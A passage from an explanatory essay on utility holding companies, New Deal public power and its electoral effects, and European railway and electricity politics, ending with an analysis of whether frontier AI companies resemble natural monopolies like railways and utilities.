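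The holding company sold engineering, construction and management services to the utilities it owned, so they could not shop around. Suppose $4 million of the $60 million in the earlier example is the true cost of engineering, and the holding company bills $10 million for it. The utility's operating costs rise to $66 million, and customers pay 8.2 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7.6. The local utility still earns exactly the 8 per cent the commission allows, while the extra $6 million goes to a company in another state.

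That profit would be 150 per cent of cost. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a history by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, reports that profits on such services ranged from 50 to more than 300 per cent. Holding companies also borrowed from their utilities without collateral and took excessive dividends from them.

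The states had little power to stop this. The Supreme Court would not let them regulate interstate commerce directly, and in 1927 it ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of electricity that a local company sold wholesale to one in Massachusetts. No federal agency could set it either. The Wabash decision of 1886 had left a similar gap in railway regulation, but Congress filled it within months. Even where state commissions had authority, Kent notes, they lacked the money and staff to match the companies' lawyers and engineers.

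### Control for a fraction of the price

A holding company also let its owners control a great deal of property with very little money. Utilities raised most of their capital from bonds and preferred shares, which paid a fixed income and usually carried no vote. Suppose a quarter of each company's capital is voting stock and half of that stock is enough for control. The table shows a utility worth $100 million with two holding companies above it, each just large enough to control the company below.

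| Company | Total capital | Voting stock | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | $100 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| First holding company | $12.5 million | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Second holding company | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |

Each layer of holding company divides the cost of control by eight. An investor needs about $1.6 million to control the utility through one holding company and about $0.2 million, or a five-hundredth of the utility's value, through two. Some systems had many more than two layers. The SEC's history reports that in 1931 each of five large systems was controlled by holders of common stock worth less than 1 per cent of its assets.

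The same structure magnified profits and losses. Kent gives the example of three utilities worth $30 million in total, with four layers of companies above them. The company at the top needs only $117,187 to buy all the voting stock in the company below it. If the utilities gain 5 per cent in value, or $1.5 million, the top company gains almost thirteen times what it invested, because the bondholders and preferred shareholders are entitled to none of the increase. A fall of less than half of one per cent wipes out its investment. Bond interest was due even in bad years, and the money for it came from the utilities at the bottom.

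Holding companies had advantages. They replaced small, inefficient plants, shared specialist engineers and raised money more cheaply than a small-town utility could. Their critics at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acknowledged that they had extended service to many small communities. But a single layer of holding company could have done all of this.

### Insull's fall and the Trade Commission's inquiry

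Between 1929 and 1936, fifty-three holding companies with $1.6 billion of publicly held securities went bankrupt. Insull's was the most famous failure. In 1930 he had borrowed heavily to buy out Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier who had acquired a large stake in Insull's companies. Insull pledged shares in those companies as collateral, and their prices kept falling. His Middle West Utilities went into receivership in April 1932, and he resigned from his companies and left for Europe. He returned under arrest in 1934, and juries acquitted him of fraud and embezzlement.

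Samuel Insull's political support had depended partly on small investors. In the 1920s many utilities sold shares to their own customers, in part because shareholders would be less likely to vote for city ownership. When Insull's companies failed, those voters lost their savings. Franklin Roosevelt, then running for president, spoke of "the Ishmael or Insull whose hand is against every man's".

*From Insull to Enron* (*Energy Law Journal*, 2005) quotes a historian who saw much of the New Deal's legislation on finance and electricity as a product of the collapse of Samuel Insull's companies. This overstates the role of the collapse. Four years before the companies failed, the Senate had already ordered the inquiry that led to the main utility law.

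In 1927 the FTC reported no conclusive evidence of a "power trust". Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana was so angry that he called for a new investigation by a Senate committee. The industry fought him, and in 1928 the Senate compromised by sending the job back to the FTC, this time with public hearings. Walsh's allies had little faith in the agency. But its hearings lasted seven years, filled about a hundred volumes and probably did more damage to the industry than a short Senate investigation would have.

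The investigators examined 18 of the largest holding companies and 133 of their subsidiaries. They found that the companies had overvalued their $8.5 billion of assets by about $1.5 billion. Some of that excess could enter the rate formula and raise customers' bills.

The FTC also investigated the industry's publicity. The National Electric Light Association and its state committees had supplied newspapers with articles, paid professors and pressed schools to drop textbooks that presented public ownership favorably. According to the FTC's account of the hearings, the *New York Times* ran five front-page headlines in a single month about ties between utilities and newspapers. The association dissolved itself in 1933, and the industry founded a new one. The companies had spent years persuading people that private monopoly served them well, and the evidence of their methods made that argument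 harder to believe.

### The death sentence

Roosevelt wanted to abolish holding companies. In February 1935 Burton Wheeler, a Democratic senator from Montana, and Sam Rayburn, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced bills to break up most of them. The industry called the central provision the "death sentence".

The SEC's history quotes a historian who called the contest "the most bitter legislative battle" of Roosevelt's first term. Companies urged their shareholders to write to Congress, and thousands of telegrams arrived. The Senate kept the "death sentence" clause by a single vote, but the House passed a weaker bill that would have regulated holding companies while leaving them almost intact. A Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama then investigated the telegrams. It found that utilities had paid for many of them and that some were signed with names copied from a city directory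 without those people's knowledge. The investigation embarrassed the industry but did not win over the House, and the final law was a compromise.

Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act on 26 August 1935. A holding company that operated across several states had to register with the SEC and could keep only one system of connected utilities in one region, unless it met strict conditions for keeping others. The act limited the layers of holding companies above a utility. It also banned holding companies from borrowing from their utilities and required them to provide services to those utilities at cost, which removed the profit on inflated engineering bills. A second part of the act gave a federal commission control of wholesale electricity sales between states, closing the regulatory gap that the Supreme Court had opened in 1927. Holding companies within a single state were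 mostly exempt because state commissions could regulate them.

Most holding companies did not register until 1938, and the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence clause only in 1946. The SEC had finished most of the break-ups by 1952. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González 2015) found that more than 40 per cent of the firms in its sample became independent companies.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, questions whether the holding companies had exploited their utilities. If they had, shares in the utilities should have risen whenever the act looked more likely to pass, because outside shareholders would soon be free of the exploitation. Mahoney found that shares in both the holding companies and their utilities fell. This is good evidence that outside shareholders thought they benefited from the structure, but much weaker evidence about its effect on customers.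 Investors may have expected stricter regulation and lower rates, which would hurt a utility's shares but help its customers.

The act left the state system in place. Local utilities kept their exclusive territories and the rate formula Insull had asked for, although some now faced competition from the federal Tennessee Valley Authority and from rural cooperatives with federal loans. But the industry lost the freedom to move money and control beyond the reach of any regulator.

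The act also banned utilities from contributing to political campaigns. Congress repealed the act in 2005, which made contributions legal in the thirty states whose own laws allowed them. Van Orden (2022), in *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, compared those states with the other twenty and found that commissions in the thirty went on to allow utilities higher returns.

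## Did public power change how people voted?

In 1930 almost every sizeable American town had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. The 1935 holding company Act reorganised the private power industry but did not make it serve the remaining farms. Two other New Deal programmes brought public power to farms, meaning electricity from government bodies or publicly financed cooperatives. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933, and Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935.

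The effect of public power on votes tests the last step from technology to realignment, in which a political settlement creates supporters who defend it. Railways and private utilities had made enemies as they grew, because customers depended on companies they could not influence. Public power used the same technology as the utilities, but voters could see that the government had brought it.

### A government power company

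The Authority grew out of a federal dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the government started during the First World War to power munitions factories and finished years after the war ended. *TVA Liberals* (Caughey and Chatfield 2026) describes the long campaign by George Norris, a Republican senator from Nebraska, to keep the dam in public hands. Roosevelt adopted and expanded his plan. The new government corporation built dams across the Tennessee Valley for navigation, flood control and electricity. It sold the power wholesale to town-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which ran the local lines. Its supporters also wanted its prices to serve as a "yardstick" for judging private companies.

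The region's main private utility group was Commonwealth and Southern, whose head, Wendell Willkie, became the Republican candidate for president in 1940. It fought the Authority in court and was slow to hand over its lines. Tupelo, Mississippi, got public power in early 1934, but most counties joined between 1936 and 1939, when the Authority bought out the main private company in Tennessee.

By 1959, when Congress made the power programme pay its own way, the Authority had received $15.7 billion in federal money (in 2009 dollars). In the early 1950s these transfers equalled about a tenth of average household income in the region. The share of the valley's farms with electricity rose from less than 1 per cent in 1929 to 90 per cent in 1954. Economists disagree about how much of this the Authority caused. Carl Kitchens found that the Authority had little effect on electricity prices, while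 Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found local economic gains that were offset by losses elsewhere.

### How farmers built their own lines

Outside the valley, private companies had mostly declined to serve farms because there were too few customers per mile of line. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) report in *Flip the Switch* that a typical Rural Electrification Administration project covered 250 miles and served about 800 customers, or roughly three per mile. The table shows what each customer would have paid per month to cover the cost of the line alone over twenty-five years.

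| Cost of line per mile | Interest rate | Monthly cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 6% | $4.03 |
| $850 | 6% | $1.71 |
| $850 | 3% | $1.26 |

The first row uses the usual rural line cost and interest rate from before the agency started work. The agency's engineers cut the cost to $850 a mile by doubling the distance between poles and leaving out bulky hardware, and it lent at about 3 per cent. Customers saved more from the lower line cost than from the lower interest rate.

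Private companies could apply for the loans too, but the agency insisted on low rates and many companies expected to lose money. About 90 per cent of the funds went to cooperatives, non-profit companies owned by their customers. To apply, a group of farmers marked the proposed line on a county map, found a wholesale supplier and sent in the plan. The agency rejected plans if the wholesale price was too high, since buying power made up about three-quarters of a cooperative's costs. Members risked only a five-dollar fee, but some utilities sent people to farmers' meetings to ask what would happen to members if the cooperative defaulted. By 1940, twenty-three states had passed the agency's model law, which exempted cooperatives from regulation by state commissions on the grounds that they regulated themselves.

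By then the loans had connected about 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number with electricity. The share of American farms with electricity rose from 3.2 per cent in 1925 to over 90 per cent by 1950.

Kitchens and Fishback measured the effect on farming by comparing 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people. They controlled for other New Deal spending and for distance from the existing grid, because the agency favoured projects close to it. In counties that received loans, the value of output per farm fell by 5 per cent between 1929 and 1939, and they estimate that it would have fallen by about 10 per cent without the loans. Loans also limited the fall in land values. They had little effect on retail or manufacturing, and no clear effect on population.

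Counties where farmers organised a cooperative may have been better placed to survive the Depression anyway. Kitchens and Fishback found no link between the loans and changes in the 1920s, before the programme existed. This makes the concern less serious, but it can't rule out differences that would show up only in a depression.

The loans were cheap for taxpayers. At the end of 1942 only 3 per cent of borrowers were behind on interest and 0.7 per cent on principal. But the low interest rate was a subsidy worth roughly a fifth of the loans' value when the agency made them.

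### Voting in the Tennessee Valley

Policy feedback tends to be strongest when a policy's benefits are large, visible, concentrated in one place and easy to trace to particular politicians. The Authority met all these conditions. In a 1945 poll, 83 per cent of white respondents in its four main states had heard of it, a share 30 points higher than among other white Southerners.

Archibald Carmichael, a Democratic congressman from northern Alabama, voted against the "death sentence" for utility holding companies in July 1935. Challengers in his own party called him a friend of the private utilities, and he retired rather than face them. His successor, John Sparkman, called himself a "TVA liberal" and became the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 1952.

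Caughey and Chatfield tested whether such loyalty was widespread. They compared 94 counties that had Authority power with other counties in the same states, weighting these to match the 94 on population, race, farm values and votes in the 1924, 1928 and 1932 presidential elections. They had to leave out Tennessee because every county there had Authority power.

The two groups began to diverge in 1948, as Republicans were starting to gain ground in the South. In 1952 and 1956 the Republican share averaged 4.8 points less in the Authority's counties than in the comparison group. The gap was smaller in 1960, reached 5.8 points in 1964 and had disappeared by 1968. Members of Congress from the Authority's districts in Alabama and Georgia also resisted the rightward turn of other southern Democrats on economic issues.

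Caughey and Chatfield found no sign that the Authority brought new people into politics, as policy feedback often does. Turnout grew more slowly in the Authority's counties and was 2.7 points behind in 1964. They think the Authority kept some existing voters loyal to the Democrats and gave Republicans less reason to organise.

The estimated effect comes mainly from Alabama and Mississippi, and to some extent Georgia, with little sign of one in Kentucky. It may also reflect changes outside the valley. Many southern Democrats resented paying taxes for someone else's cheap electricity. If that pushed voters elsewhere towards the Republicans, part of the gap comes from their resentment rather than from gratitude in the valley. Caughey and Chatfield left out the counties next to the Authority's territory, but resentment could have spread much further.

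The Authority slowed a realignment that was already under way, largely over civil rights, but only for about sixteen years. It did not cause a realignment by the definition used here. White Southerners accepted the Authority partly because it left segregation alone, and nearly all the politicians it helped opposed civil rights laws. The gap then closed as Black Southerners gained the vote and George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, ran for president as an independent. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much the end of federal subsidies contributed.

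### Did electricity help Roosevelt?

Auerbach (2021), in *Electrification, Health and Distributional Politics*, found an earlier effect. He followed 223 counties through the four presidential elections from 1932 to 1944 and compared each county's vote before and after it signed a contract for Authority power, allowing for national swings. Roosevelt's share of the vote was about 3 percentage points higher with a contract. In the quarter of counties that were least Democratic in 1932, the difference was 6.3 points. Roosevelt's support was declining in most places by then, so the Authority seems mainly to have limited his losses.

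Caughey and Chatfield found no clear effect on presidential votes in those years. Their result may differ from Auerbach's because only Auerbach's data include Tennessee. A more worrying possibility, which they raise, is that Auerbach allowed for national swings but not for swings in individual states. If Roosevelt's vote held up in a state for reasons unrelated to electricity, and that state had many Authority counties, Auerbach would have wrongly attributed some of that support to the Authority. The later estimates are therefore more reliable than Auerbach's estimate of 3 points.

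Auerbach also tried to test whether voters responded to electricity's benefits or just to its arrival. Death rates fell after counties signed contracts, especially from respiratory disease, probably because electric stoves and heaters replaced smoky ones. But counties where deaths fell more did not swing further to the Democrats. He concludes that voters rewarded the visible new service rather than its benefits. That goes too far, because few voters would notice a change in their county's death rate, and they may have rewarded benefits that anyone could notice, such as a washing machine or an electric pump.

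### What happened outside the valley

The evidence on the rural cooperatives is much weaker. *Electrifying Populism?* (Anastasopoulos, 2024), a draft paper, uses county returns for House elections and the change in each county's distance from the nearest large private power plant, treating a shorter distance as a sign of electricity from the loan programme. The abstract reports less voting for populist third parties in the South, but the paper also states that the South had no third parties in this period. In its southern results, the Democrats lost votes and the Republicans gained them, mainly in Virginia, North Carolina and Tennessee, where Republicans had long had support in the mountains. Results for the Farmer-Labor Party in the Midwest are mixed.

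Distance to a power plant is a poor measure of whether a farm had electrical service. The Rural Electrification Administration mostly financed lines, and only about 3.7 per cent of its early loans went to generating plants. A large new private plant was more likely to belong to an ordinary utility than to a cooperative, and a farm could be close to one and still have no connection. The paper therefore provides little evidence either way about how the cooperatives affected votes.

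County election returns also count against the idea that the New Deal won over the countryside. *The Public Agglomeration Effect* (Serlin, 2024) finds no consistent urban-rural divide outside the former Confederacy before 1936. In that year's election, urban counties moved further towards the Democrats than rural ones did, and the divide has lasted. Serlin's explanation is that government services cost more per person where people live far apart, so rural voters get less for their taxes. The cooperatives had only three customers per mile of line, which fits the point about cost. But the Rural Electrification Administration was just eighteen months old at the 1936 election, so that vote can't show how farmers responded to getting power.

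### Delivery or relief?

Electricity was a small part of the New Deal, and jobs on relief projects reached many more places. In *Did the New Deal Solidify the 1932 Democratic Realignment?*, Kantor, Fishback and Wallis (2012) examined whether counties that received more federal grants in the 1930s had moved further towards the Democrats. They compared each county's average Democratic vote for president in 1952–60 with its average in 1896–1928.

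A simple comparison shows almost no effect of relief and public works spending on the Democratic vote. But the government may have sent more money to places that were in trouble or where Democrats were weak, which would hide any gain. Differences in spending that came from geography help avoid this problem. For example, counties on large rivers received more public works money because they had ready-made projects, such as dredging and docks. Estimates based on these differences show that raising relief and public works spending from nothing to the average of $277 a person added about 10 percentage points to the Democratic vote in the long run.

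The size of that estimate is doubtful. For the 1936 election, the river method gives an effect of relief spending thirty to forty times larger than the simple comparison does. Big rivers also attracted dams, so the estimate may include some of the effect of public power. The study counts grants but not repayable loans, which were the cooperatives' main source of money.

Kantor and colleagues found that a county's swing to Roosevelt in 1932 left little trace in its later voting, much as Key had found in New Hampshire. Each extra point he gained between 1932 and 1936 was associated with about a third of a point more for the Democrats in the 1950s, and gains between 1936 and 1940 lasted about as well. But federal payments to farmers for leaving land idle brought the Democrats no lasting gain, perhaps because landowners took most of the benefit while tenants and labourers lost work.

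Relief from hardship doesn't explain the voting in the Tennessee Valley, though it may well explain much of the national Democratic majority. The gap in the Valley opened after the Depression and was widest when the Republican candidate was hostile to the Authority. Dwight Eisenhower called it "creeping socialism", and Barry Goldwater wanted to sell it. The gap was narrower in 1960, when Richard Nixon supported the Authority and his opponent, John F. Kennedy, had voted against some of its funding.

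The 1964 result is the most informative because the subsidies had ended five years earlier. Voters seem to have been defending a service they already had at least as much as rewarding the party that brought it. Goldwater's opposition to civil rights laws complicates this because it won him votes across the Deep South, but Caughey and Chatfield's comparison within states removes some of that effect.

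If threats to the Authority moved votes, the Democrats' advantage depended partly on Republican hostility to it. By accepting the Authority, Nixon took away a reason to vote against him, much as Iowa's main parties had weakened the Populists by passing farm reforms early. The programmes survived, and by 2013 cooperative utilities served more than 42 million people in forty-seven states, according to Kitchens and Fishback.

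## Did railways and electricity have the same political effects in Europe?

Private companies owned nearly all American railways and most American power stations, and their opponents asked government to restrain them. In much of continental Europe, governments planned the main railway lines, often paid for them and sometimes owned them. If the technology caused the American conflicts, Europe should have had similar ones regardless of who owned the railways. If Europe didn't, private ownership or American elections and courts may have caused the American conflicts.

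### Private railways in Britain

Britain is the closest comparison, because private companies built its railways too. Parliament began regulating them decades before Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. An act of 1844 made companies run cheap daily passenger trains, and an act of 1854 banned undue preference between customers. Parliament added a railway commission in 1873 and had maximum rates revised after 1888. Like American farmers, British farmers complained about railway rates, in their case that imported food travelled from the ports for less than home produce, but they never formed anything like the People's Party. They were a small part of the electorate, and much British freight could go by sea.

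Electricity in Britain moved towards public ownership without a great scandal. From 1882 the law let town councils run the supply themselves or eventually buy out private suppliers. A Conservative government created a public board in 1926 to build a national grid. In 1948 a Labour government merged more than 500 suppliers into a nationalised industry. Most of them already belonged to councils, so much of the change was a transfer of ownership from local to national government.

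### Who got a line

After Italy unified, its government planned a large railway expansion. Bonfatti, Facchini and colleagues used close elections to test whether politics shaped the plan. A district that the government's ally barely won should be much like one that he barely lost, so a difference in railways between them probably comes from the election result. The state was more likely to plan a line in a district whose representative sided with the government. Within districts, the track was more likely to cross towns that had supported the winning candidate. Italian politicians used railways to reward their supporters, whereas in the Crédit Mobilier scandal a railway promoter had used shares to keep politicians friendly.

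In Denmark only the state could permit a railway, and farmers wanted a say in where it went. *Tracks to Modernity* (Görges, Rove and colleagues, 2025) describes how cattle exporters in Jutland asked for a line running south to Hamburg. National liberals wanted Denmark to depend less on German markets, and preferred lines to harbours that served England. The compromise of 1861 gave the liberals an east-west line and sent the north-south one through the fortress town of Fredericia. Three years later Denmark lost Schleswig and Holstein in a war, which made reliance on Hamburg harder to justify.

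Danish farmers also took an economic quarrel over railways to government. But they were asking for a railway on a particular route, while the American farmers who formed the Grange already had railways and objected to their charges.

### What trains did for governments

Railways directly increased the government's power in Sweden, whereas in the United States the railways' behaviour led government to seek new powers over them. *Railroads and Reform* (Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall, 2022) examines the Swedish case using village schools in 1868. Parishes had to provide schooling, but many chose cheap travelling schools over permanent ones, and local priests cared mostly about the catechism. In 1861 parliament created national school inspectors, who pushed for permanent schools and for lessons in history and geography. The inspectors had little formal power and worked mainly by shaming districts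 in their reports, so they had to visit in person.

Peter Wingren, an inspector who lived in Lund, covered six church districts. He could reach three by horse in a day. Two others were too far away for that but had railway stations, and the sixth was 44 kilometres away with no station. Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall compared 170 such districts across the country. If both the inspector's home district and the district he inspected had a station, the share of children in permanent schools was 14 to 18 percentage points higher, against an average of 35 per cent. The difference was much smaller where the inspector lived within 30 kilometres of the district.

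The most persuasive check concerns districts that had a station but whose inspector did not live near one. Their schools were hardly different from those in districts with no railway, so the general prosperity that a railway brings probably doesn't explain the result. Lines that were planned but not yet built made no difference either. But the data cover only one year, so they can't show whether schools changed when the railway arrived. The evidence on history and geography lessons is weaker.

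Suandi and Weber (2021), in *Railroads of the Reich*, asked whether better transport also made people accept the state's authority. They studied Prussia, whose government bought up most of the private main lines from 1879. They followed 238 constituencies through the thirteen national elections from 1871 to 1912, while the German network grew from about 20,000 to 65,000 kilometres. Because military planners had shaped much of the network, Suandi and Weber treated the new lines as largely independent of local politics. They measured legitimacy by turnout, which rose across Germany from 51 to 84.9 per cent. They attributed only about a quarter of a percentage point to better railways, canals and shipping.

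That estimate is unreliable. In the paper's regression table, a 1 per cent rise in a constituency's market access goes with about 0.3 percentage points more turnout, but the text gives a hundredth of that figure. If the table is right, the effect could be far larger. It could also be spurious, because the paper does not control for the national rise in turnout, which had many other causes.

Turnout is also a strange measure of loyalty in this period, because a worker who voted for the Social Democrats counts in this study as accepting the regime. The party, which Bismarck had tried to suppress, increased its share of the vote from 3.2 to 34.8 per cent.

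### What trains did for the opposition

Swedish railways also helped people who wanted to change the government. Melander (2020), in *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation*, followed 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910, recording which had a temperance society, a free church (a Protestant congregation outside the state church), a trade union or a left-wing party. By 1910 these movements had about 700,000 members in a country of 5.5 million, and all wanted to extend the vote, which relatively few Swedes had.

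Comparing places near railways with places farther away could mislead, since the elite who planned the railways may have steered them away from troublesome places. Melander therefore used two national plans from 1845 and 1854. The state adopted neither, but both influenced what it built later, so a municipality near a planned route was more likely to get a railway for reasons unrelated to its politics. His estimates imply that doubling the distance to a railway cut the chance of having any of these movements by about 6 percentage points, against an average of 51 per cent. He reports 9 points, but that is the effect of a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of distance, and a doubling is about 0.7 of a unit. He calculates that better access to railways explains about a tenth of the movements' spread.

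Melander's most useful finding for the American comparison is that movements were more common where more passengers had arrived the year before, while freight made no difference. Controlling for the post and the telegraph changed this result little, which fits historians' accounts of travelling preachers and agitators. Most of the American voting studies measure the cost of moving crops, so they would miss this effect.

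The Danish evidence is similar but weaker. Görges and colleagues tracked 1,589 parishes and estimate that a railway raised a parish's population by 7 per cent, partly by drawing people from elsewhere in Denmark. In 1920, 4.5 per cent of parishes with a railway had a folk high school, a boarding school for rural adults inspired by the pastor N. F. S. Grundtvig, compared with 2.5 per cent of parishes that never had a railway. The founders of one school moved it to a station town in 1890. Community houses were only slightly more common in parishes with a railway. Görges and colleagues consider the results for schools and community houses less robust than the one for population. The schools matter to the comparison with America because they helped prepare farmers to run cooperatives. Danish cooperative creameries flourished, unlike most of the Farmers' Alliance's cooperatives.

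In Europe's multi-ethnic states, railways encouraged some minorities to seek autonomy or independence. *The Train Wrecks of Modernization* tracks the territories of ethnic minorities within each state, across most of the continent, from 1816 to 1945. It records when a group first claimed autonomy or independence, began a separatist war or seceded. On average, one of these events occurred in 1.1 per cent of territories a year. A territory's first railway raised the yearly probability by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the method, roughly doubling or tripling it. A test using simulated railways, placed according to where people lived before the railway age, found an effect of similar size. The effect came mostly from large minorities in poor, weakly governed states, particularly in the Russian and Ottoman empires.

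The separatism study also suggests why the same technology strengthened some states and weakened others. Separatism fell by about 0.8 points where journeys to the capital became much shorter, but rose by about 0.3 points where journeys within the minority's own territory did. Russia's new line to Warsaw carried the troops that crushed the Polish revolt of 1863, but railways in the Polish lands later helped separatists to organise. The two estimates are less reliable than the study's main one, because travel times changed gradually and for many reasons. The study leaves out Ireland, which had private railways and one of Europe's most successful independence movements.

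### Electricity and Swedish strikes

American conflicts over electricity were mostly about who should own the supply and what it should cost. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) studied how electricity affected relations between workers and employers in early twentieth-century Sweden. The early grid spread outwards from hydroelectric plants, so a parish's distance from a plant affected when it got power, regardless of its previous labour relations. Strikes increased after electricity arrived.

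VoxEU's *Electricity adoption, technological change and social conflict*, which summarises an earlier version of the study covering 2,487 parishes, reports that the strikes that followed electrification were mainly offensive, for gains such as higher wages, rather than defensive, against wage cuts or worse conditions. The strikers were not trying to stop the machines, and strikes were most common in sectors that needed more workers. Molinder and colleagues conclude that electricity gave workers a stronger bargaining position, which they used. Like many American Populists, the strikers were not simply people whom the technology had made poorer.

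### Does ownership explain the difference?

The table sets out who controlled each network and whom people opposed.

| Study | Place and period | Who built or controlled the network | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonfatti and colleagues | Italy, late 19th century | State planned and funded lines | Districts and towns competed for government favour |
| Görges and colleagues | Denmark, 1847–1920 | State approved every line | Farmers and liberals disagreed over routes |
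| Cermeño and colleagues | Sweden, 1868 | State built trunk lines | Parishes resisted national inspectors |
| Melander | Sweden, 1881–1910 | State trunk lines, some private branches | Movements demanded the vote |
| Suandi and Weber | Prussia, 1871–1912 | Mostly the state | None measured |
| *The Train Wrecks of Modernization* | Continental Europe, 1816–1945 | States and private companies | Minorities opposed central government |
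| Molinder and colleagues | Sweden, early 20th century | State, towns and private companies | Workers struck against employers |

Ownership seems to have affected who received the complaints. In the United States and Britain, customers complained about companies and asked government for help. Where a government planned the lines, it had to deal with the complaints itself, and in Italy and Denmark these were about routes. The Swedish movements and the separatists also targeted governments, but over the vote and self-rule, and they used the railway to reach people.

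This evidence is weaker than it looks, because none of these studies measured complaints about freight rates or compared state and private lines within one country. State railways set their prices much as private ones did, as Taussig noted, so their customers had similar reasons to object. Differences in voting rights are an equally plausible explanation. Most white American farmers could vote, so they could start a party over freight rates, while many Swedes were still campaigning for the right to vote.

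Of the five links from technology to realignment, control over something many people needed appeared in every country, although on the continent the state often held it. The gains were uneven everywhere too. Railways also made organising easier in very different places. In the United States, for example, research cited by Görges and colleagues found that trains and telegraphs spread the temperance protests of 1873–74. This part of the chain probably comes from the technology. But in Europe the organisers were often not the people who had lost out from the railways, and their demands had little to do with railways.

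Governments gained new powers over private companies mainly in countries that had private companies to regulate. Britain gained these powers without a farmers' revolt, and its judges could not strike down an act of Parliament. The mass farmers' party and the long struggle with the courts seem to have been specific to the United States.

The European evidence is weakest for the last link, in which a settlement creates voters who defend it. The Italian routes suggest that politicians expected railways to win votes, but they don't show whether railways did. Britain's electricity industry stayed publicly owned until 1990, though not necessarily because voters were protecting the settlement. The evidence from the Tennessee Valley is better, but even there the effect on presidential voting eventually disappeared.

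## Do AI companies hold the kind of power that railways and utilities held?

American farmers depended on railways, and many had only one within reach. State commissions later gave electric utilities the same power over households by granting each company its own territory. Much of the economy is coming to need what AI companies sell, but so far their customers can buy it from competitors.

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third among the world's models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Another Google model had held first place three weeks earlier. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by some months.

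The companies' costs look more like a railway's. A lab spends heavily to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, before the model has any customers, and each extra question then costs little to answer. Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document the company filed before it sold shares to the public. A railway in the 1880s similarly owed its bondholders interest even when its trains were empty. But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, while the towns along a railway could not move.

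Anthropic can carry the risk for now. It has about $131 billion in hand, had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and was valued by investors at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November. OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

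In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania argued that machine learning might be a natural monopoly, citing railways, electric grids and telephone networks as precedents. Training costs a great deal and each query very little, so the average cost falls as a system answers more queries, and one large supplier is cheaper than two. A popular system also collects more data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users.

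Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small relative to the market they open up. Their rough figures for OpenAI in 2025 are perhaps $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to answer users' questions, and $13 billion in revenue. On those figures, if a rival trained an equally good model and took half the customers, the total cost of serving everyone would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, or about 17 per cent. In the earlier example of two railway lines, the second line raised the cost of each ton by 50 per cent. One firm is still cheaper, so Narechania is right by the strict definition, but the waste from having two is modest and customers may gain more than that from the competition.

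They also argue that an AI company's lead is unlikely to last, because the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, by one estimate they cite. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a line that cost $1 million to build would have cost a competitor $125,000 two years later, and no railway could have kept a town dependent on its line for long. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, which reported spending just over $5 million in late 2024 to train a model well ahead of GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. They acknowledge that the $5 million leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible.

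Although last year's models are getting cheaper to match, the newest are getting more expensive to build. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months. Customers have plenty of suppliers if they are content with last year's quality, but only two or three if they need the best. Goldstein and Salib accept that companies with the newest models may be able to charge monopoly prices for tasks that no open-weight model can do. They expect each such monopoly to last only months and think it is a useful reward for innovation.

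Falling prices fit their account. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input for its o3 model, and that August it charged $1.25 for the more capable successor, GPT-5. But prices also fell during the railway rate wars, which ended in pools and mergers. AI could be at the same stage, since a few well-funded labs are cutting prices while one of them loses more than it earns.

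The best evidence against the view that AI companies hold the kind of power railways and utilities held is how easily newcomers entered the market. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib's cost figures are harder to defend. The $1 billion covers one training run, but a lab trying to stay near the front has to keep paying for research and for the next run. They treat OpenAI's losses as investment in growth. But if the company must keep investing to avoid falling behind, that spending works like a fixed cost, and the true cost gap between one supplier and two is wider than 17 per cent.

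The argument about user data has held up less well than the argument about costs. Since late 2024, labs have improved models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good practice problems matter more for this than a large number of users. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) also finds that the fear of monopoly through data is overstated. User data could matter again if models have to learn practical jobs, such as an electrician's, by watching people do them.

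### Where a bottleneck could form

Models are only one part of the AI supply chain. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few firms dominate chips and cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib agree that both markets are more concentrated than the market for models. The table adds electricity to these layers and lists agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as the application most likely to become a bottleneck.

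| Layer | Main suppliers | What would show a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them and TSMC of Taiwan makes them; Google and AMD compete with Nvidia | Margins stay high for years despite new entrants, and scarce chips go to favoured buyers |
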